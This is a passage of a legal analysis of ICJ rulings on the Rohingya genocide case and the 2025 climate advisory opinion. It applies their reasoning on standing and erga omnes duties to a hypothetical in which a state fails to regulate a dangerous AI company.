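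Eleven other parties to the Convention, including Canada, Germany, the Maldives and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, intervened to give the Court their views on how to interpret the treaty. The Court heard the parties in January 2026 and delivered its judgment in November. It had never before found that a state had itself committed genocide. In 2007 it found only that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, and in 2015 it found no genocide in the claims that Croatia and Serbia brought against each other (Amos, 2026, *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*).

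According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, the judges accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people had died and found that about 392 villages had been partly or wholly destroyed. The International Court of Justice's main findings and orders in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) were as follows.

| Finding or order | Votes |
|---|---|
| Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine | 9 to 6 |
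| It failed to prevent genocide by individuals acting alongside its forces | 9 to 6 |
| It failed to punish genocide | 11 to 4 |
| It failed to enact the legislation that the Convention requires | 14 to 1 |
| It failed to preserve evidence, as the Court had ordered in 2020 | 11 to 4 |
| It must investigate suspects and, where the evidence warrants it, prosecute them | 13 to 2 |
| It must give assurances and guarantees of non-repetition | 9 to 6 |
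| It must make restitution | 10 to 5 |
| It must pay compensation for what restitution cannot repair | 10 to 5 |

The judges voted fourteen to one to reject The Gambia's claim that Myanmar had openly incited civilians to genocide. They also found too little proof that Myanmar had imposed measures intended to prevent Rohingya births, one of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia alleged.

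The six dissenters, who included Xue and Kress, wrote a joint opinion about intent. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group in whole or in part, and the Court infers that intention only if the conduct has no other reasonable explanation. The dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation. The close vote on genocide is therefore weak evidence of whether a non-injured state may sue.

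### Reparation at the request of a non-injured state

The 2022 judgment allowed The Gambia to ask for a finding of breach and for the breach to end, but it did not settle whether a non-injured state could also obtain reparation for the victims. While the judges were deliberating, Verfassungsblog's *Remedies as the Real Test in The Gambia v Myanmar* (2026) raised the possibility that they would find a breach but offer little more than a declaration and general exhortations.

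For the first time, the Court ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), by Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig. Article 48(2) allows such a claim, but the International Law Commission had presented it as partly new law, and Myanmar argued that states had hardly ever made one. The nearest precedent Hofbauer and Janig mention is an arguable one, the Netherlands' submissions in an arbitration with Russia over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship.

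The Court based the order on the same common interest that had given The Gambia standing, but it treated standing to request remedies as a separate question. A good practical argument supports its answer. When a government harms its own people, no other country can claim compensation for them as its nationals. If a non-injured state could ask only for the breach to stop, the victims would get nothing for the harm they had already suffered.

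The Gambia receives no money for itself. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, describes restitution measures that benefit only the Rohingya, including safe and voluntary return and family reunification. Myanmar must also return or replace lost property. Where restoration is impossible, it must compensate the Rohingya as a community and as individuals.

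Myanmar must report within two years on the restitution it has made, the amount of compensation, and how it would pay. The Court will settle those matters in a later phase. How the money would reach the victims is therefore still unclear, and Article 48 leaves the same gap. Moffett (2026), in *Repairing a Genocide*, observes that reparation schemes for survivors already exist, but that none has expressly based eligibility on a state's commission of genocide.

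The order on guarantees of non-repetition may matter more to states that face a future danger. The Court used to presume that a state would act in good faith and not repeat conduct the Court had declared wrongful. Hofbauer and Janig report that claimants overcame this presumption only when the respondent had openly defied the Court's interim orders. In 2026 the judges considered how serious the breach was, what kind of obligation Myanmar had broken and how likely it was to do so again. They pointed to the continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and Myanmar's persistent denial that any harm had occurred. They did not mention the presumption of good faith.

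However, the Court refused to order Myanmar to give all Rohingya citizenship, because it considered such an order beyond what was appropriate. Judge Leonardo Brant and Navanethem Pillay, the judge whom The Gambia had chosen, criticized this refusal. The Court did order Myanmar to pass legislation, but the Convention already requires parties to enact such laws. A state that wanted the Court to make another country license its AI laboratories would have a much stronger case if a treaty already required licensing.

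### Myanmar's response and the prospects of compliance

The day after the judgment, a spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called it unfair, according to Agence France-Presse's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026). The government continued to deny genocide and stressed that the judges had not been unanimous. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the judgment is nonetheless final and that Myanmar cannot appeal.

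Myanmar's record gives little reason to expect it to comply willingly. The Court found that, after the 2020 order to preserve evidence, Myanmar burned and destroyed what remained of at least five Rohingya villages and built at least one government base on the site of another. Even a willing government would struggle to bring the refugees home, because the Arakan Army, a rebel force, has taken over much of Rakhine. About 1.2 million Rohingya live in the camps at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, according to Amos.

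If Myanmar does not comply, The Gambia can ask the UN Security Council to act under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter. Velez mentions this route in a statement for the International Commission of Jurists (*Myanmar*, 2026). Any permanent member of the Council can veto a resolution to enforce the judgment. The United States vetoed such a resolution in 1986, when Nicaragua sought to enforce a judgment against it. China also has a veto, and its foreign ministry responded to the Myanmar judgment with concerns about judicial overreach.

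Political pressure seems more likely than enforcement. After the judgment, Britain expelled Myanmar's defence attaché, and the report due within two years will give the Court and other governments something definite to judge Myanmar by. But even with standing to claim reparation, The Gambia has very little power to make Myanmar pay.

### Other claims by states that are not injured

Several other governments have followed The Gambia's example. In June 2023 Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria under the Torture Convention, mostly over how the Syrian government treated its own people. The Court provisionally accepted that both countries had standing because of the common interest of the convention's parties, and in November it ordered Syria to prevent torture.

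South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Israel did not contest South Africa's standing at the interim stage, and in January 2024 the Court ordered Israel to take measures to prevent acts of genocide. The Myanmar judgment is likely to affect that case, according to *Top UN court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya minority* (Rose, 2026). The judgment should help South Africa argue that it can ask for reparation, but South Africa must still prove that Israel had genocidal intent.

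Nicaragua extended this approach in March 2024 when it sued Germany, accusing it of failing to prevent genocide and of helping Israel to violate international law, mainly by supplying it with arms. In April the Court declined to order interim measures but also refused Germany's request to remove the case from its list. Nicaragua may face the obstacle that defeated Portugal in *East Timor*, because the judges might have to decide whether Israel acted unlawfully, and Israel is not a party to the case.

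These cases show that governments now regularly use the right to sue in the common interest. But in each case the violence had already claimed victims when the case began, so none of these governments was asking the Court to act against a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

### What the case depended on

The Gambia could rely on a treaty with more than 150 parties, including Myanmar, and the Court had explained in 1951 that those parties shared a common interest. No treaty of similar reach requires governments to keep dangerous AI systems under control, so State D might have to rely on customary law.

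Article IX of the Genocide Convention gave the Court jurisdiction, and customary international law has no equivalent. Even a widely ratified treaty with such a clause might not bring the leading AI countries before the Court. The United States and China are both parties to the Genocide Convention but made reservations to Article IX.

The Rohingya were also an identifiable group whose losses the Court could order Myanmar to repair. A claim about AI risk would usually have no such beneficiaries, because the danger extends to everyone and nobody has yet lost a home or a relative to it. State D could not then seek reparation on anyone's behalf. It could still ask that A stop the breach and guarantee not to repeat it, since neither remedy requires a victim. State B is an exception, because it has already suffered damage.

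The Court was also judging past events, with the help of witnesses and UN investigators. State D could prove some past conduct too, since A's laws and inspection records would show whether A had supervised the company. Only the disaster would lie in the future, and whether that defeated D's claim would depend on what the duty required. In its 2007 judgment on Srebrenica, the Court held that a state must act to prevent genocide as soon as it learns of a serious risk, but breaches the duty only if genocide takes place. If the duty to prevent an AI disaster worked the same way, nobody could establish a breach until the disaster had happened. To succeed earlier, D would have to rely on a duty that A breaches simply by failing to take care.

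## The 2025 climate advisory opinion: a duty to all states to prevent diffuse harm

The duty to prevent transboundary harm is a duty to take care, so a state can breach it through neglect. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice stated in an advisory opinion that states owe this duty to the whole international community with respect to greenhouse gases. This is the closest precedent for a danger that many states cause and all states face. The Court could build on two earlier cases, one about mining and one about whaling, but neither had settled much.

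### Seabed mining and whaling

In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an opinion on companies that mine the deep seabed, which belongs to no state. Each company needs a state to sponsor it, and the chamber had to say what the sponsor must do and who could claim if the mining caused damage. Paragraph 180 of the opinion, quoted in *Open the Floodgates* (Urs 2025), refers to the "*erga omnes* character" of the obligations to preserve the environment of the high seas and the seabed. The chamber gave this as a reason why every party to the Law of the Sea Convention might be able to claim compensation, but said little more about it.

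Australia's case against Japan, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, went further in practice, but the Court did not discuss standing. Japan had issued permits to kill whales in the Southern Ocean for research, and Australia argued that this was commercial whaling in disguise, in breach of the 1946 whaling convention. Australia did not try to show that it had suffered any injury. Japan disputed the Court's jurisdiction but not Australia's standing, and the Court ruled against Japan in 2014. Soon after the judgment, Urs suggested in *Are States Injured by Whaling in the Antarctic?* that Japan had accepted Australia's legal interest, but admitted that this was conjecture. The judgment is weak authority on standing because nobody raised the objection. The Court also decided the case only under the whaling convention and left aside Australia's claims under other rules.

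### What the General Assembly asked

The climate opinion began with a campaign by law students at the University of the South Pacific, who persuaded Vanuatu's government to take it up. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted Vanuatu's request without a vote, and 132 of its 193 members co-sponsored it, according to Courtoy in *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague*. The Assembly asked what obligations states have to protect the climate from greenhouse gases. It also asked what legal consequences states face when they have caused significant harm, with respect to countries that are "injured or specially affected" or particularly vulnerable, especially small island states.

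More countries and organizations took part than in any previous case before the Court. Verfassungsblog reports that the African Union and more than 45 African states made submissions, stressing that high-emitting countries should be held responsible for their past emissions.

The Court answered both questions in general terms. It declined to say that any particular state had broken the law or been injured, and most of the later criticism concerns this choice.

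### A duty that applies before harm occurs

Early cases on transboundary harm involved damage one country did to another, such as smelter fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States. The International Law Commission's draft articles on preventing such harm do not cover the high seas or other areas outside state control, as Institut de Droit International (2023) points out. But in 1996 the Court had said that states must also respect the environment of areas beyond national control, and in 2025 it applied the duty of prevention to the climate system as a whole.

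Under the *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025), the duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet occurred. The Court assessed risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and it required more care as either increased. A government must have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. It must also actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger. The care required also depends on the available technology, international standards (including non-binding ones) and the state's resources.

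Lawyers disagree about whether a careless state is in breach before any harm occurs. Most of the advisory opinion suggests that it is. The Court said in paragraph 409 that a state commits a wrongful act if it does not exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm, and in paragraph 433 that responsibility does not depend on whether the act causes harm. But in paragraph 429 it described the wrongful conduct as acts or omissions "causing significant harm to the climate system". It also did not explain why this duty differs from the duty to prevent genocide, which a state breaches only if genocide takes place.

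Paragraphs 409 and 433 probably deserve more weight, since they set out the general rule, while paragraph 429 describes a case where harm has already happened. But the Assembly had asked about states that had caused harm, so the judges did not have to decide a case of risk without harm.

### From common goods to a duty owed to everyone

In the central passage, paragraphs 439 to 443, the Court observed that "certain rules of international law relating to global common goods" may produce obligations *erga omnes*. It said that all states have a common interest in protecting global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas, which all states use but none owns. It therefore concluded that obligations to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, "in particular" the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, are obligations *erga omnes*.

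As Urs notes, the only authority the Court cited for this was the International Law Commission's 2022 commentary on peremptory norms, which relied on the 2011 seabed opinion. The Commission also wrote more narrowly than the Court, referring to rules on "common spaces" and especially areas that are the common heritage of humankind. A common space is a place, such as the deep seabed, while a common good could be a stable climate or, on a generous reading, anything whose protection benefits every country.

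Urs considers the citation misleading, because the Commission's members disagreed about this issue when drafting guidelines on protecting the atmosphere. The members left open whether the duty to protect the atmosphere was an obligation *erga omnes*. According to *Standing to Bring Claims for Environmental Harm in Areas beyond National Jurisdiction*, some supported the idea, while others thought its legal consequences were not yet clear.

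The words "in particular" also leave the scope of the ruling uncertain. The better reading is that states owe the duty to prevent transboundary harm to the whole world only when the harm threatens a global commons, because the common interest in such a commons was the only reason the Court gave. The ruling could also be read to mean that states always owe this duty to the whole world, even when a factory poisons a single river, but a country on another continent has no obvious share in that river. Under the narrower reading, a claimant relying on a duty owed to all states would have to show that any other cross-border danger, including AI, threatens something comparable to the atmosphere.

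### Is a common interest enough?

In earlier cases the Court relied on more than a common interest. In 1970 it mentioned the importance of the rights involved, and in 2012 it noted that requiring a special interest would often leave no state able to complain. Neither factor appears in the climate passage. Urs infers that the Court now treats a common interest in compliance as sufficient alone, a condition that a great many treaties would meet.

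Jackson and Paddeu think the opinion can be reconciled with the earlier cases. On their account, the Court has usually established a common interest and then looked for either the importance of the obligation or the impossibility of performing it separately towards each state. An obligation's link to a common good establishes the common interest. It often establishes the second element too, since a government cannot protect the atmosphere for one neighbour but not another.

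Jackson and Paddeu still find no clear test in the opinion. If only "certain" rules about common goods create duties to everyone, a link to a common good cannot be enough. Yet the Court based its conclusion directly on the common interest, which every common good involves by definition. They recall that James Crawford once asked which international obligations do *not* in some sense protect a collective interest. All states benefit from reliable international post and common aircraft radio frequencies, but few people would want every state to be able to bring a claim over a lost parcel.

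Jackson and Paddeu's reading seems better, because the Court went on to cite its 1970 and 2012 decisions with approval and gave no sign of abandoning their reasoning. The climate also meets every proposed test, so the opinion doesn't show how the Court would treat a duty that met only one of them. A claimant relying on another common good would be wise to argue importance and indivisibility as well.

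### The climate treaties

For treaty obligations, the Court relied on the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the 2015 Paris Agreement, which both call climate change "a common concern of humankind". In paragraph 440 it said the obligations under these treaties are owed *erga omnes partes* (to all the other parties). In the next paragraph it referred only to the "main mitigation obligations", which concern cutting emissions.

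Jackson and Paddeu ask whether the second statement narrows the first or illustrates it. The Paris Agreement also requires developed countries to provide money to developing ones. If every obligation in it is owed to all the parties, a country that neither gives nor receives this money could complain when a donor fails to pay. It probably could not if only the main duties to cut emissions are owed to all the parties. The narrower reading fits better with the Court's remark that treaties protecting common interests create such obligations "with respect to some provisions".

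Several participants argued that the climate treaties have their own system for dealing with failures and so displace the general law of state responsibility. The Paris Agreement has a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" compliance committee and a mechanism to help countries cope with loss and damage. The Court replied that special rules displace the general ones only if the two are inconsistent or the parties show a discernible intention to exclude the general ones. It found no such intention, so the committee, which cannot settle disputes or order remedies, does not replace an ordinary claim.

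Customary law also binds countries that stay outside the treaties or leave them. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, gives the example of the United States, which still has those customary duties after withdrawing from the Paris Agreement.

### Who may claim, and for what

In paragraph 442 the Court quoted Article 48(1)(b) of the International Law Commission's articles and concluded that any state may invoke responsibility for a breach of the customary climate obligations. The Court had previously upheld claims by non-injured states only under treaties. Foster reports that scholars regard this as the first time the Court accepted that any state may invoke the breach of an obligation *erga omnes*.

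Urs objects that the Court extended its reasoning on standing from treaties to custom by analogy. She argues that the judges in the torture and genocide cases justified standing by interpreting the treaty at issue, whereas custom has no text to interpret. She is right that the Court offered little support for the extension and cited no examples of states making such claims. But the Court's 1970 remarks did not depend on a treaty, and it would be strange if every state had a legal interest in the duties described there but no state could act on it.

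A claimant still needs the other state's consent to jurisdiction (Papadaki, 2026, *In a general manner*). The climate treaties do not provide that consent, because their disputes clause allows a case to go to the Court only if the parties have separately agreed to this, and very few have.

Paragraph 443, on remedies, follows Article 48 closely. A non-injured state can demand an end to the breach and can claim reparation for others but not for itself. Jackson and Paddeu observe that the Court had never before acknowledged the right to claim for others. The judges cited no practice to show that this right had become custom since 2001, when the Commission presented it as partly new law.

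It is still unclear who would receive the money for climate damage. Jackson and Paddeu mention the UN Secretariat and the existing loss and damage fund as possibilities.

The part of the opinion on stopping a breach may be more useful to a state that wants to prevent a disaster. The Court said the responsible state may have to revoke the laws, licences and other measures that make up the wrongful act. It may also have to use all means at its disposal to reduce its emissions to the extent needed to comply with its obligations.

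### Many contributors to one harm

Climate change results from the emissions of many countries, and some participants argued that this made it difficult or even impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The Court addressed this argument in paragraphs 425 to 438 by separating several issues that the participants had treated as one.

The Court began with the word "attribution", which climate scientists use for working out how much each cause contributed to an event and lawyers use for deciding whether conduct counts as a state's own. The Court saw no special difficulty with attribution in the legal sense. The wrongful act is the state's failure to take appropriate action, rather than the emission itself, and that failure may include its decisions to license or subsidize fossil fuels. If a private company emits the gas, the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate the company,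 so there is no need to attribute the company's conduct to the state. Foster calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion.

The Court then said that when many states are involved, each injured state may bring a separate claim against each state that has committed a wrongful act, without having to pursue the others. It relied on its 2022 ruling on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it had said that responsibility for parts of an injury may have to be divided among several actors. A state therefore cannot escape a claim by pointing out that other states acted just as wrongfully.

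The Court considered causation relevant to reparation but not to breach. Some participants argued that nobody could prove a causal link between one country's conduct and a particular loss, and others wanted the Court to presume one. The Court rejected both positions and kept its usual test, a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, which it considered flexible enough for climate change.

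Suppose a storm destroys a harbour on a small island. The island's government would first have to show that climate change contributed to the storm or made it worse, a question the Court thought could often be answered using science. The government would then have to show how much of the damage came from the wrongful conduct of the country it was suing, which the Court left to be decided case by case.

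National emissions figures would help with this second step but would not be enough. The Court noted that scientists can calculate each country's total contribution, past and present. But the wrongful act is the failure to regulate, so the claimant would presumably have to estimate how much lower the other country's emissions would have been with proper regulation, and what difference that would have made to the harbour. The Court acknowledged that the causal link is "more tenuous" than with local pollution, but said it is not impossible to establish.

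If the exact extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a single overall sum within the range the evidence supports. According to Papadaki, Mārtiņš Paparinskis, in a March 2026 report for the International Law Commission on compensation, cautiously read the opinion as suggesting that this approach suits climate change particularly well.

A state that only wants the breach to end can avoid most of these problems. It must prove that the other government failed to take care, but not that this failure caused any loss.

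### Does damage to a global commons injure every state?

Another of Urs's criticisms could have larger consequences. The General Assembly had asked about injured and specially affected states, terms from Article 42, but the Court explained at more length what non-injured states may do under Article 48 and did not mention interdependent obligations. Urs finds it "not at all obvious" why a breach of duties protecting the atmosphere or the high seas could not injure all the states to which they are owed. If it did, each state could claim reparation for its own losses and take countermeasures.

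Interdependence, one possible basis for this view, suits emissions poorly. The Commission doubted that environmental obligations are usually interdependent, and experience with the Paris Agreement supports its doubt. The United States lawfully left, and the agreement continued. If the departure of such a large emitter does not release the other parties from their obligations, one party's breach is unlikely to do so. The argument would be stronger for a commons that a single defector could ruin, because the other states' restraint would then achieve nothing.

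A country could more easily argue that the harm has reached its own territory. The traditional duty to prevent transboundary harm protects each state's land and people, so a country that loses its coast to the sea is arguably injured even if many others lose theirs too. Australia made the same kind of argument about nuclear fallout on its soil. The Court seems to have expected such claims, since it said that climate change may involve "a plurality of injured or responsible States". But this argument would not help a state whose only complaint was damage to the open ocean.

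In its boldest form, the argument is that every state has a share in the commons, so damage to the commons is damage to each of them. *Standing to Bring Claims for Environmental Harm in Areas beyond National Jurisdiction* shows that this becomes difficult when the only loss is to the environment itself, because no particular state has suffered anything that a court can measure. Other losses are easier to attribute to particular states. If pollution closes a fishery on the high seas, the countries that fished there lose income, and if a government pays to clean up the pollution, it can claim that expense.

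Treating every state as injured in that last situation would bring back much of the 1996 draft, which the Commission abandoned. It would also leave little room for the distinction the Court drew in paragraph 443 between injured and non-injured states, though Article 48 would arguably still cover breaches that do no damage, such as a late climate plan. Nearly 200 governments would have the remedies of a victim whenever someone harmed the atmosphere, and the Court is unlikely to have meant that without mentioning it.

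The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel has proposed a compromise under which a state counts as specially affected if it has "some reasonable nexus to the damage suffered", beyond a general interest in protecting the resource. A country that had long fished a damaged stock would qualify, and one that paid to contain the damage might too.

### Small island states and Judge Yusuf's criticism

Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia, a former president of the Court, agreed with the result but called the approach "extreme formalism". According to Jackson and Paddeu, he faulted his colleagues for not examining whether small island states, the least developed countries and others badly affected by rising seas were injured states under Article 42. Papadaki reports that he also accused the Court of rewriting the Assembly's question while claiming only to interpret it.

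The Court said in paragraph 109 that specially affected and particularly vulnerable states are in principle entitled to the same remedies as "other injured States". The word "other" implies that these states are injured too. But vulnerability is not one of the tests in Article 42, and the Court did not explain how a vulnerable state would meet them. It added to the confusion in paragraph 443 by referring to "injured States or specially affected States", although under Article 42 a specially affected state is one kind of injured state.

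Yusuf's criticism is convincing on this point. The Court acknowledged that small island states face greater harm than most countries and that rising seas may threaten their existence. Such harm distinguishes them from most other states, as the Commission's test requires. The judges could have said so without accusing any emitter of a breach.

### The case for a general answer

The Court has a good defence against the wider complaint that its opinion is too general. No state was on trial, and the Court had not examined evidence about any one country's laws or losses. Naming the injured states and the wrongdoers would have come close to deciding disputes between governments that had not consented to a case. The Court said expressly that it was not prejudging future claims.

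Papadaki adds that the opinion's general language has made it more useful. The International Law Commission drew on the opinion throughout its work in 2026, including in the first report on due diligence by its member Penelope Ridings. Papadaki concedes that the report does not clearly identify the factors a court should consider.

The finding that states owe climate duties to all other states is also easy to defend. The Court described climate change as "an existential problem of planetary proportions", which easily meets the test of importance. No state can perform the duty towards only some of the others. And if claimants had to show a special injury, perhaps no state could bring a claim over damage to the open ocean. These reasons support the conclusion better than the ones the Court gave, but they still do not provide a test for whether duties to prevent other dangers are owed to all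 states.

The judges adopted the opinion unanimously, which is rare, but they voted on its formal conclusions. Those conclusions do not mention obligations *erga omnes*, so the vote does not prove that every judge accepted the reasoning in paragraphs 439 to 443. According to Jackson and Paddeu, only Yusuf and Dire Tladi of South Africa mentioned the subject in separate writings. Xue Hanqin, who had dissented on the standing of non-injured states in 2012 and 2022, also wrote separately but did not repeat her objection.

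### Legal weight and later developments

An advisory opinion does not bind any state, including those that asked for it, and nobody can enforce it. It can still carry great authority as a statement of binding law. Foster expects governments and litigants to rely on the 2025 opinion in this way, and she reports that it was widely welcomed. The opinion does not establish that any government has broken the law.

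Georg Nolte, the German judge, worried that the opinion might give "false hopes" about climate litigation. Urs fears that such a broad right to claim will make governments less willing to let the Court hear environmental disputes. That is plausible, since a government that accepts the Court's jurisdiction over such disputes now risks a case from any other state that has also accepted it, not only from a neighbour it has harmed.

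The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may soon add to the law. In May 2025 the Pan African Lawyers Union asked it for an opinion on African states' climate obligations, and the request was still pending in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026). Because the request concerns a regional human rights charter, the court will probably say more about what governments owe to people than about which other states may complain.

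## A foreign AI program under existing law: who is injured and who can claim

No international court has ruled on what states owe one another over a dangerous AI system. In the four-state example, State A has failed to regulate an AI company, an earlier system has damaged State B, State C is A's rival, and State D has no AI program of its own. To bring a claim, B, C or D must identify a duty that A has broken and show that it is entitled to invoke the breach.

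The existing duties that most plausibly apply are the customary duty to prevent transboundary harm, which the International Court of Justice applied to greenhouse gases in 2025, and the duty to protect life under human rights law. Lawyers dispute whether either duty requires a government to control AI. If either does, and A has broken it, the legal position of B, C and D depends on which duty A broke.

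### The duty to prevent transboundary harm

Most cases about this duty have concerned pollution, but the duty may extend beyond the environment. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted separate articles on preventing transboundary harm, which cover harm to persons and property as well as the environment. They apply to a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so they cover a small chance that an AI system would escape and kill millions of people abroad.

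However, those articles apply only to activities that could cause harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of economic policy, such as a rise in interest rates that weakens a neighbour's currency. If an escaped system disabled the safety controls of a foreign chemical plant, the consequences would clearly be physical. If it emptied bank accounts, A could argue that the loss was purely financial and therefore not covered by the duty.

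The other states could reply by citing a broader principle from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how this principle applies to computer networks. France, Germany and Japan have said that states must take reasonable care to stop harmful cyber operations from their territory. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule. This disagreement matters because an escaped AI system would probably reach other countries through computer networks.

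Even if the duty covers AI, A may owe it only to particular countries. In *Pulp Mills*, a case Argentina brought over paper mills on a river it shared with Uruguay, Uruguay owed its obligation to Argentina. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, contrasts this with the climate opinion, under which states owe their duty to the international community as a whole. A's program is a single, known source of danger, like the paper mills, but it endangers every country, as greenhouse gases do.

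### Does the climate ruling reach beyond the environment?

The wording of the climate opinion gives some support to a claim about AI. In paragraph 440, the International Court of Justice said that rules on "global common goods, such as the climate system" may create duties owed to all states. The words "such as" imply that there are other common goods. As Völkerrechtsblog points out, the Court also said that the duty to prevent harm was "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm".

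But the Court reached its conclusion "in the present context" and relied on a common interest in "global environmental commons". All its earlier judgments on preventing harm came from disputes about cross-border environmental effects. It also said that it could only identify existing obligations, not anticipate new ones. To help establish how much care governments must take, it used climate treaties that nearly every state has joined. A judge deciding a case about AI would have no comparable treaties.

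Some powerful governments already resist the ICJ's climate change opinion in its original field. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly called on all states to comply with the opinion, which it described as an authoritative contribution to clarifying existing law, according to Le Moli (2026), in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*. The vote was 141 in favour and 8 against, with 28 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Israel were among those opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026). IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* reports that one delegate called the Court's approach an overreach into state sovereignty.

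A minority of states cannot stop a customary rule from developing for everyone else. But a new rule generally does not bind a state that objected clearly and persistently while the rule was forming. By objecting in this way, the United States could deny that a new duty on AI applied to it, even if most governments accepted the duty.

One way to test whether the Court's reasoning extends to AI is to apply the factors it has used to identify duties owed to all states. The easiest factor to show is the importance of the rights involved, since a system capable of killing much of humanity threatens the right to life everywhere. But a system that could only disrupt foreign payment networks would not threaten rights of the same importance. Because the Court has now recognized a duty of care owed to all states, A can no longer easily object that it was merely careless.

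The duty to contain the system also cannot be split into separate duties between pairs of states, but duties to take other precautions can be. If A discovered that the system could break into hospital computers, it could warn only its allies. A duty to warn therefore looks more like a set of separate duties, one to each country at risk.

The common good is harder to name. Unlike the atmosphere, computer networks run through cables and data centres that companies and governments own, mostly on some state's territory. A claimant could name human survival as the common good. That claim has substance, but it describes the absence of a disaster rather than a shared resource, and one could say much the same about protection from pandemics or financial collapse.

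The climate ruling therefore extends most plausibly to an AI danger that threatens human life globally. A claimant would have to persuade a court that importance and indivisibility are enough without a shared natural resource. No court has yet accepted this for a duty of care. For lesser dangers, state A more likely owes its duty separately to each state the system may harm.

### The duty to protect life

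*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments developed this principle mainly for the environment, but the paper traces its spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology.

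The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, the main worldwide treaty on the right to life, forbids states from killing people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats by others. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, said in 2019 that the duty to protect covers reasonably foreseeable threats and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies.

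The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities, such as running a waste tip or a reservoir near people's homes. It expects governments to license and supervise these activities, even if a private company carries them out. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments must do the same for AI and keep assessing its risks.

Their argument would help D because A would be in breach as soon as it failed to make adequate rules, so D would not have to wait for a disaster.

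Druzin and colleagues also cite in their notes a good deal of authority against their position on the precautionary principle. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized the principle as a general or customary rule. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice did not accept that a precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in 2019, but only in discussing environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues use a passage from James Crawford to illustrate a weaker reading, under which the principle justifies early regulation but does not require it.

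The case for regulating AI may not depend on precaution being a general rule of law, though, because the Committee treats the duty to respond to foreseeable threats as part of the right to life.

### An uncertain probability

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. When police fail to protect someone from a killer, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. A claim about extinction would probably fail this test.

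Druzin and colleagues prefer the Human Rights Committee's broader approach. They cite a 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. The decision supports their position less than they suggest, because the Committee found no breach of the right to life, reasoning that Australia still had time to protect the islanders. State A could likewise argue that it still had time to regulate, although this would be less convincing if an AI system might escape without warning.

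A government could hardly claim it had no warning. A 2023 US government research plan mentioned the "existential risk" associated with artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also warned of a possible existential risk (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, 2026). A week later he called on governments and AI developers to act urgently (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

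Such warnings show that governments know a disaster is possible, but not how likely it is. This uncertainty probably has more effect on how much A must do than on whether it must act at all. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulating AI for existential risk now would sacrifice certain benefits to avoid a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts it for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein wants governments to choose the least costly means of achieving their ends. On that approach, A might have to inspect laboratories and require incident reports long before it had to ban anything.

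### People abroad and states outside the Covenant

It is also unclear whether A must protect people in other countries. Article 2 of the Covenant refers to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States has long read this as excluding people abroad. The Human Rights Committee says the right to life protects them too if a state's activities affect their lives in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. Druzin and colleagues cite a similar 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and say the principle "clearly" covers AI.

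In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by young people in Portugal against other countries over climate change, because the claimants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice declined to specify when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory.

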